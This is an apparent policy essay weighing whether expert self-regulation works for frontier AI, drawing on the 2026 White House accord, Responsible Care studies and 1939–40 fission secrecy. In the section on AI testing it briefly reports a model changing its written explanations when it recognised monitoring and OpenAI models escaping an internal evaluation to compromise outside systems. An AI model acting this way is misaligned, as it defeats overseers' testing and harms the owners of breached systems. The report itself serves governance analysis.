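# Does Self-Regulation by Technical Experts Work? Lessons from Nuclear Energy, Biotechnology and the Internet for Frontier AI

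## Experts who write their own safety rules: the cases and the terms

Self-regulation means that the people or firms who work in a field write and apply its rules themselves, without a legal duty to do so. Experts in several dangerous or fragile technologies have tried it, often before any government acted. In 1939 physicists began asking one another not to publish results on nuclear fission. In 1974 molecular biologists put off some of their own experiments with recombined DNA. Engineers wrote the standards the internet runs on, and American nuclear utilities have inspected each other's plants since shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The largest AI developers are now writing their own safety rules, and the older cases are the best available evidence on whether that is likely to work.

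On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised four layers of control, quoted at length in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration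 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Binding law is mostly new or still pending. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, the states have acted before Congress. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a California law in force since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. Congress is considering several bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have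 not agreed on what a final law should include, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". For now, much depends on what the companies choose to do.

### Where self-regulation begins and ends

Ogus (1997) observed in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on law and economics, that lawyers use "self-regulation" to mean a collective constraint, in which a group holds its members to something the market alone would not have got from them. A company's private quality manual does not qualify. By that standard, an AI company's own safety policy does not count as self-regulation until competitors accept the same rule or somebody else can hold the company to it. Everyday usage is looser and covers single-company policies as well. The difference matters because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes but needs other people's agreement to change a shared rule.

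In technical fields self-regulation has taken three forms, and they work by different means.

Scientists sometimes restrain their own research by agreeing not to publish a result, or not to run an experiment until they understand it better. No inspectors enforce these agreements. Scientists keep them to protect their reputations, and because they need the approval of journals and funders to have a career.

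Technical standards are specifications that engineers write and a committee publishes. They spread if other people build to them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body behind most internet protocols, works this way, publishing its standards in open documents called Requests for Comment. It cannot compel anyone to follow them, but it has some independence, and once refused a US government request to alter protocols so that officials could more easily get lawful access to communications. Equipment that does not follow a protocol usually cannot communicate with other equipment, so people have a strong reason to comply. That reason is missing when a standard mainly protects other people's networks.

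In another form of self-regulation, firms police their own industry. Competitors pay for a common body that sets requirements, visits members, grades them and may expel them. This form is the closest to what governments do, and AI developers are now moving towards it. The AI field began with self-regulation by scientists. In 2017 researchers met at Asilomar in California, the site of a famous 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, and produced 23 principles for AI (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). A list of principles suited a research community, but the bodies that now need rules are companies with customers and shareholders.

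Under government regulation, by contrast, a public authority makes the rules and can punish people who break them. Many arrangements fall between the two, and Ogus sorted them along two scales. The first measures independence from government, from rules wholly private to a group to rules that a minister must approve. The second measures legal force, from purely voluntary standards, through norms that a group enforces by ostracism, to rules that courts will enforce. Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, went further and argued that the state is only one regulator among many, because professions, associations and technical committees routinely regulate without government's involvement or approval.

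Two arrangements in that middle ground often pass for self-regulation. In the first, a public body supervises a private one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, but brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want an AI body modelled on FINRA (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In the second, the state requires each firm to write its own rules and then enforces them. Scholars since the 1980s have called this "enforced" or "mandated" self-regulation, and *Management-Based Regulation* brings the two labels together. California's law is close to this arrangement, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide most of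 its contents. Safety frameworks were voluntary in 2025 and are therefore partly mandatory in 2026, though the documents may look much the same.

Ogus gives the usual economic case for letting practitioners regulate themselves. They know their field better than officials do, so they can write and revise rules more cheaply, they find it easier to check on one another, and the industry bears the cost. An old objection, which Ogus quotes from the economist John Kay, is that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". An agency run by its own members may use its rules to keep newcomers out and prices up. Researchers have found good evidence that lawyers, dentists and sellers of eyeglasses have gained in this way, and weaker evidence for architects and some medical professions. Because these studies concern licensing and prices, they show that experts will bend rules towards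 their own interests but reveal little about whether experts can prevent a rare disaster.

### The terms used for AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips until the model can write, program and carry out long tasks. Nobody specifies the model's abilities line by line, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do.

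In pre-release testing, a developer's staff and sometimes outsiders try to make a model do harmful things, such as breaking into a computer or helping to design a pathogen, and record how often it oversteps its instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that bad outcomes in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use fell from 18.8% with one model to 3.4% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A safety framework is a published document in which the developer states which abilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do if tests show that a model has them, such as tightening security or holding back the release.

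Two features of this testing have no close parallel in the older fields. First, a model, unlike a bacterium or a reactor valve, can behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised monitoring and changed its written explanations accordingly. Second, a model can cause harm before its release, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, as well as government systems in Australia and Canada.

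### The historical cases

The cases below range from a letter-writing effort by a few physicists to an industry body with inspectors. "Restraint" means scientists limiting their own research, "standards" means engineers' specifications, and "policing" means firms setting conditions for one another or for their suppliers.

| Case | Form | Who wrote the rules | What they feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission papers, 1939–1940 | Restraint | Leo Szilard and other physicists, later with journal editors | A German atomic bomb |
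| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Restraint | Molecular biologists around Paul Berg | New microbes that might cause cancer or other disease |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Restraint | Influenza researchers | Escape or misuse of a strain that spreads between mammals |
| Embryo editing, from 2015 | Restraint | Biologists and national academies | Unsafe changes that children would inherit |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Restraint | Biologists, some of whom had worked towards it | Bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not resist |
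| Internet routing security, from 2014 | Standards | Network engineers and operators | Traffic diverted by mistake or by attack |
| Screening of DNA orders, from 2009 | Policing | Companies that make synthetic DNA | A customer who orders a pathogen's genes |
| Nuclear plant operation, from 1979 | Policing | American electric utilities | Another Three Mile Island |
| Web certificates, from 2005 | Policing | Browser makers and certificate issuers | False certificates that let an attacker pose as a trusted website |

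The dates mark when organised rule-making began rather than when the experts began to worry. In most of these cases, they feared something that had not happened yet. The clear exception is the nuclear utilities, which acted only after a reactor core had partly melted.

### How far AI resembles the older fields

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation report (Vermeer, 2024), makes the most direct comparison. It compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four criteria: whether each carried serious security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, posed high barriers to newcomers, and involved physical objects that somebody could control. Vermeer judged that nuclear technology met all four. The internet had no serious safety risk at its start, and its barriers fell over time. Encryption was risky and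 had military uses, but anyone could write it and there was nothing physical to control. Genetic engineering was risky and depended on physical materials, but it was open to many laboratories and did not have both civilian and military uses.

That last rating is debatable. Vermeer treated biological weapons as a separate matter and limited the rating to the time of the 1975 conference. Sundaram notes that the conference also left biological warfare off its agenda. So the "no" reflects these choices about scope at least as much as the technology itself.

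Vermeer then matched these examples to three possible futures for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to controllable hardware, nuclear governance is the closest guide. If it poses little risk, internet governance is the closest. If it is dangerous and cheap, the governance of genetic engineering may help, and the US government's long and mostly failed effort to restrict encryption is a warning. Vermeer concludes that AI resembles all of these examples in some ways but fully matches none.

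The comparison omits several cases relevant to self-regulation: the physicists' secrecy of 1939–1940, the utilities' inspections after 1979, web browsers and DNA screening. Its nuclear chapter concerns weapons and treaties between states, where, as Vermeer says, private parties had little part. A finding that nuclear treaties suit AI badly would not be evidence against the utilities' inspection scheme, so it helps to consider the differences one at a time.

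Fewer parties must agree on safety rules in frontier AI than in biotechnology or the internet. About 150 molecular biologists came to Asilomar in 1975, and the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international rules for AI could concentrate on five to ten companies. That ought to make agreement easier, but other developers are close behind. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed American models by a little over four months, and many open-weight models come from China. The leading companies have also signed different promises. Anthropic and OpenAI joined both the White House accord and the "Paris call", a declaration by six governments and ten AI companies that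 includes some independent testing. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

AI most resembles nuclear energy in its physical bottlenecks. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield states openly that the argument depends on progress continuing to require ever more computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. A finished model is also a file, and once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, control over the chips gives little control over the model. Encryption then becomes the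 closer parallel. A frontier model may therefore belong to Vermeer's expensive and controllable future when a company trains it, and move towards the cheap and dangerous one as open equivalents appear.

The biologists of the 1970s had a great advantage in that they agreed on the hazard. Their technical question was narrow, and their fairly small community took the risk seriously. Embryo editing raised ethical questions and involved more money and many more interested parties, and consensus broke down. Vermeer found no consensus about AI in 2024 and predicted that a moratorium would fail without one; many signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a pause had carried on anyway. That judgement now needs some updating, because the heads of rival companies have signed the 2026 accord, which lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. They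 have not agreed on how likely the worst outcomes are or on what they would give up to avoid them.

The financial incentives are also very different in AI. Most of the biologists of 1974 worked in universities, where a delay meant losing time and perhaps credit for being first. The utilities of 1979 were businesses, but most were local monopolies that seldom competed for each other's customers. AI developers compete directly, and some are preparing to sell shares to the public. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but that commercial motives matter a great deal as cheaper rivals catch up. An expensive testing requirement might both prevent an accident and keep a small competitor out of the market, and an outsider would have trouble telling which purpose had shaped it.

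The last factor is speed. Vermeer invokes the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, which holds that a technology is easy to change before people can see its harms and expensive to change afterward. Biologists had some time to deal with this dilemma because their science moved at the pace of laboratory work. They published a call for restraint in 1974 and held a conference in 1975, and federal guidelines followed in 1976. As AP notes, only two years ago people knew AI mainly for simple jobs such as looking things up and making images; today's leading models solve long problems independently and write their own internal code. If the Mozilla estimate is right, a two-year process like the biologists' would last about six times as long as the leading models' head start over models that anyone can download.

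## Deciding what would count as success, and why members are tempted to cheat

With rivals only months behind the leading developers, nobody running a safety scheme for AI can wait decades to learn whether it works. It helps to settle beforehand what "works" means, because the people involved tend to count different things. A trade association counts signatures and an inspector counts breaches, while the public mostly wants to know whether anybody got hurt. Each of the later cases will face the same four tests:

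- Adoption: did those who could cause the harm accept the rules?
- Obedience: did they then follow them?
- Outcome: did the harm fall?
- Counterfactual: would it have fallen anyway?

Adoption means coverage, the share of those able to cause the harm who are bound by the rules. A scheme can have many members but low coverage if the most dangerous firms stay out. Obedience is harder to establish, since many schemes rely on members to report on themselves. Judging the outcome requires measurements of the harm from both before and after the scheme began. The counterfactual is usually the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same industry without its scheme. The best substitute is to compare members with similar firms that did not join, which is impossible if every firm joined.

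### Why a clean record proves little

Success is hardest to judge for the disasters people most want to prevent, because they are so rare that a good record may be luck. The rule of three is a rough statistical guide to how much luck is possible. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from finding the rate *p* that would produce a clean record one time in twenty. The chance of no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*) and equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3.

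American reactors have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. An average of about 98 working reactors over 47 years gives roughly 4,600 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year). That record is still consistent with a rate as high as 3 serious accidents per 4,600 reactor-years, which in a fleet of 94 reactors would mean one every 16 years or so. The total is an estimate, but using 4,400 or 4,800 reactor-years instead would only change the interval to 15.6 or 17 years.

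The true rate is probably lower than that, but the record does not show how much lower. If the rate were one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of no accidents in 4,600 would be 63%. If it were one in 100,000, the chance would be 95%. A scheme that cut the rate tenfold would have done a great deal of good, yet the clean record would favour the lower rate by only about 1.5 to 1.

AI developers have much shorter records. If ten companies each went three years without a catastrophe, they would have 30 company-years between them, and the yearly risk at each one could still be nearly 10%. The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is a poor assumption when the models change every few months. Three safe years with weaker models are therefore worse evidence about the next model than you would conclude from the calculation alone.

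Evaluators therefore look at events common enough to count, such as near misses, rule violations, small accidents and routine pollution. These are useful stand-ins for the disaster if they have the same causes, but can mislead otherwise. For example, a factory may prevent falls very well and still be unprepared for an explosion.

### The free rider's calculation

Firms can want a safety rule and still do better by breaking it. Suppose, using invented numbers, an industry has ten identical firms. Proper care costs a firm 10 a year and cuts its yearly risk of a serious accident from 1% to 0.2%. An accident costs the firm that has it 500. It also costs each of the nine rivals 400, because customers, investors and officials cannot easily tell a careful firm from a careless one.

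Care lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth 4 (0.008 × 500) to the firm that pays for it and 28.8 (0.008 × 3,600) to its nine rivals together. The industry therefore saves 32.8 through a precaution that costs 10, but the firm that pays gets back only 4 and is 6 worse off. The table gives one firm's expected yearly cost, including its share of the losses from its rivals' accidents.

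| | The other nine take care | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes care | 18.2 | 47 |
| The firm does not | 12.2 | 41 |

Every firm would rather all ten took care (18.2) than none did (41), which is a good reason to found an association and sign its code. But whatever the others do, a firm saves 6 by being a free rider, meaning one that skips the work.

To deter cheating, the association has to make the expected penalty greater than 6. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by what the cheat then loses, so that loss must exceed 24 if inspectors catch one cheat in four, and 120 if they catch one in twenty. Expulsion is enough only if membership is worth that much. A few firms may take care without the threat of a penalty because they would lose more than 1,250 from an accident of their own. This may be why large, well-known companies are often the first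 to organise.

The calculation so far leaves out the public. Suppose that an accident also costs outsiders 10,000, so that one firm's care saves outsiders 80 a year, and that this care costs 50 instead of 10. Society would gain 112.8 for 50. But ten firms that considered only their own interests would reject the precaution even if they could enforce it perfectly, because it would save them only 32.8 in total. Such firms would count harm to others only insofar as it led to lost sales, lawsuits or new laws.

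An accident at one company does hurt others in its industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured this effect in the American chemical industry. It tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed somebody. An average accident cost the firm responsible about 1.4% of its share price. The industry's worst disaster came in December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the shares of other firms in the same line of business. In the five years after it, an average accident took off about 1.1%. The invented example, in which rivals lose 400 when the firm responsible loses 500, is therefore plausible for an industry in crisis, but its figure for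 rivals would be too high in calmer times. Reactor operators drew the same lesson from Three Mile Island. After that accident, the founding chairman of their institute called each licence-holder "a hostage of each other licensee".

### Responsible Care

The chemical companies' response to Bhopal is the best-measured case of industry self-regulation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The companies needed to repair their reputation, because the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified the procedures and staff a company needed, but let it choose its own targets.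 One code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount.

Enforcement was weak, and a member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, and that antitrust law limited the penalties competitors could agree to impose on each other.

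King and Lenox counted 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, out of about 1,500 in the industry, but these firms owned about a third of the plants. As one would expect from the free-rider calculation, members tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than other firms of their size and type. Economists call this adverse selection. Poor performers have the most to gain from a scheme's good name, so they are drawn to join if it cannot keep them out.

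There is little evidence on whether members followed the rules. They were supposed to make their environmental and safety policies public, so in 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after the association had introduced reviews by other companies, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

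The evidence on pollution is much better, because American plants must report their toxic emissions to a public register. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for its size and sector. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, so the overall fall is not evidence that the programme worked. In the simpler comparisons members improved more slowly, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. That stricter method relies on firms that joined or left the programme, and few did.

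A comparison like this can mislead if the firms that join differ from the rest, perhaps because they had unusually stubborn pollution problems and hoped for advice. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using influences on membership that should not themselves affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care would become cheaper for Dow as a whole, and its Louisiana plant might end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the paper estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so on this estimate membership set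 a plant back roughly four years.

The size of that increase is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee, and found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Neither version supports the idea that members cut pollution more than they would have outside the programme, and nor does the work of King and Lenox. Responsible Care may have pushed non-members to improve, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them, in which case comparing the two groups would hide part of its benefit. The timing fits, since non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 and members' did not, but nobody has shown that the programme was the cause.

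### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants, but they also ran larger and more hazardous plants. To separate the programme's effect from this difference, the researchers used the fact that the law already required some firms to reduce certain air pollutants. Those firms could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment that captures fumes does not prevent explosions or falls. On this basis, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

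A modest reduction in accidents is plausible, but a fall of two-thirds is much less certain. When they instead matched each member plant with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows that the larger estimate rests on 304 accidents and is significant only at the 10% level. Their model also implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year but 6.70 of the kinds that the codes covered. The second group is part of the first, so the two numbers cannot both be right.

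Any benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that either the programme helped mainly at the start or the rest of the industry caught up.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that one programme could reduce accidents but not pollution because the two differ in what they cost the firm and what they save it. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability bills, and a manager can prevent some of them just by paying attention, with help from workers who do not want to get hurt. To cut pollution, a firm often has to buy equipment or redesign a process, and it may earn nothing in return because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals. In the invented example, a firm needs the threat of a penalty to take care that costs 10 and saves it 4, but if the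 care costs only 3, a reminder from other chief executives might be enough. Another possible explanation is that managers took the safety codes more seriously because Bhopal was an accident.

The comparison suggests that a voluntary code is most likely to get AI companies to take precautions that already serve their financial interests, such as protecting valuable model files from theft, and least likely to get them to delay a profitable release for long.

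Responsible Care succeeded in one respect. Barnett and King found that after it began, an average accident did negligible damage to other firms' share prices. This damage fell mainly for accidents at member firms, and non-members benefited as much as members. The companies had opened their plants to visitors and talked to local officials, which may have convinced investors that an accident at one firm did not indicate problems across the industry. This helped the industry, but losses in other firms' share prices were not the harm that the public wanted to reduce. Preventing those losses may also have weakened the case for spending money on safety. If rivals lose nothing from an accident, care in the invented example saves the whole industry 4 and still costs 10, so not even the association has a financial reason to insist on it.

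Members may have had another reward that did not depend on better conduct. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that government safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to participating plants and may have been more lenient on those visits.

Critics had long blamed the programme's failings on the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions, although a 2013 working version had suggested a fall. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents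 at 1,136 plants, but accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a small effect. Still, the certifiers were checking management practices, and a company can have all the required procedures and keep polluting. The auditors AI companies are now hiring under the White House accord could have the same problem if they check only that a safety process exists.

### Conditions for the cases to test

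Several authors have tried to work out when self-regulation is likely to succeed. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, written during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is the closest comparison to this one. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 possible precedents for AI and kept six. Loke defines self-governance as private coordination, with little government involvement, on problems not obviously related to profit. The definition draws on Stephen Maurer, who had written with Sebastian von Engelhardt about industry schemes for dangerous technologies. Loke consulted Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* (2020), a book about how research communities manage dangerous knowledge, more than any other work.

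Such efforts seemed more likely when the danger was prominent, government looked ready to step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers and at least a few eminent scientists gave their support. Gatekeepers include journals, which matter to academics, and large customers, which matter to companies. Four suppliers had 80% of the synthetic DNA market, for instance, and pharmaceutical companies pressed their suppliers to screen orders. No single condition was decisive. The physicists of 1939 organised their secrecy without any threat of regulation, and Loke counts their effort as one of the two most successful.

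Loke acknowledges that the cases are few, that many come from biology, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the conditions. Another limit is that the conditions are meant to explain why self-regulation begins, and a scheme can begin without working. Responsible Care followed a notorious disaster, and its founders wanted to spare the industry further regulation. Those two conditions led to high-profile adoption but no detectable reduction in members' pollution.

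King and Lenox proposed that informed outsiders, independent of the trade association, should be able to investigate members and impose penalties. This condition bears more directly on whether members obey the rules. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, adds that the more effective programmes have a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change. The table lists these proposals as hypotheses, with the kind of evidence that would count against each.

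| Condition | Why it might help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is prominent | Members believe that an accident could happen to them | A scheme that takes hold while the danger is still abstract |
| Government may step in | Failure becomes more expensive for the whole field | Good conduct without the threat, or cheating despite it |
| The field is small | Members can agree more easily and notice who cheats | Wide obedience in a large field, or defiance in a small one |
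| Gatekeepers support the rules | They can refuse to publish, fund or buy, which is a penalty without a law | Rule-breakers who keep their access, or obedience where no gatekeeper exists |
| Eminent scientists support the rules | Colleagues trust their judgement of the danger | Famous signatories whom most of the field ignores |
| Informed outsiders can check and punish | The expected penalty can exceed the gain from cheating | Obedience without outside checks, or continuing harm in spite of them |
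| Members have a forum for revising the rules | The rules keep up with the technology | Old rules that go on working, or constant revision with no effect on conduct |

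## Withholding dangerous findings: atomic physicists in 1939–1940 and cryptographers since

The physicists who studied uranium in 1939 and 1940 tried twice to keep their results from Germany. The first attempt failed within weeks, but the second, a year later, prevented the publication of almost every sensitive American paper on the subject. The danger and many of the people were the same both times, so the two attempts make an unusually good comparison.

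In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, when they found that a neutron, one of the particles in a nucleus, can split uranium. If each split releases enough neutrons to cause at least one more, a chain reaction follows, which could provide the energy for a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. In 1935, while living in England, he proposed that physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reactions he had in mind would not work, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

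### Szilard's first attempt

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart pieced together what happened next from private papers and interviews. By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, unemployed and trying to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious. Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was possible and thought caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

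On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the only other one close to finding out whether fission releases neutrons. He explained the danger and promised to cable if the New York physicists agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

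The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority, and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read the French results without sharing their own.

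Szilard's friends meanwhile drafted a plan that would have kept findings secret while largely protecting physicists' credit for them. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite serious doubts. A group in Washington that had published related work agreed to withhold future papers. The planners also enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*, which left only the French still to agree.

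The French refused in early April. Their cable called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work, though that group had seen only a harmless side effect of fission. The French also refused because Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His group feared that if someone else published first, they would lose credit and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and would have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

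Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, three of them alerted the government in two separate letters. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, and its paper helped start the German research that Szilard wanted to prevent.

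### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who had the most to lose by not publishing. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

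For a while the physicists withheld papers one at a time. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which anyone designing a reactor would want to know. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", as Szilard recalled. George Pegram, the senior physicist whom both men had accepted as a judge in 1939, eventually asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did. Loke treats this reluctant decision as a turning point because of Fermi's standing.

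In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

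Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these favours into a system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and proposed a censorship committee through its research council. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who posted them to a handful of physicists and told the editors the result. The committee passed harmless papers and held back the rest. Breit promised the authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The arrangement was voluntary throughout, and the Smyth Report congratulated American scientists on "their complete cooperation".

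The war was the most important change. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The war also removed the free-rider problem that had defeated the first attempt. In 1939 an American physicist who withheld a result could expect a French physicist to publish it first. By the summer of 1940 the French and British had stopped publishing, so American physicists who stayed silent no longer lost the credit to a foreign rival.

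The source of the request also mattered. In 1939 it came from Szilard's circle of friends, and in 1940 from a committee of the National Academy that worked through the journals. The editor of the *Physical Review* had also supported the 1939 plan, but one journal's support was not enough by itself. It became decisive only when all the physicists who still wanted to publish depended on American journals. The threat of regulation played no part in either attempt, because the government had made clear that it would do nothing.

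### What the secrecy achieved

Of the results physicists withheld, Fermi's carbon measurement is the most likely to have affected the war. Most reactor designs need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that pure graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. German physicists tested graphite later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argues that publication could have changed the direction of their work, and that it might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

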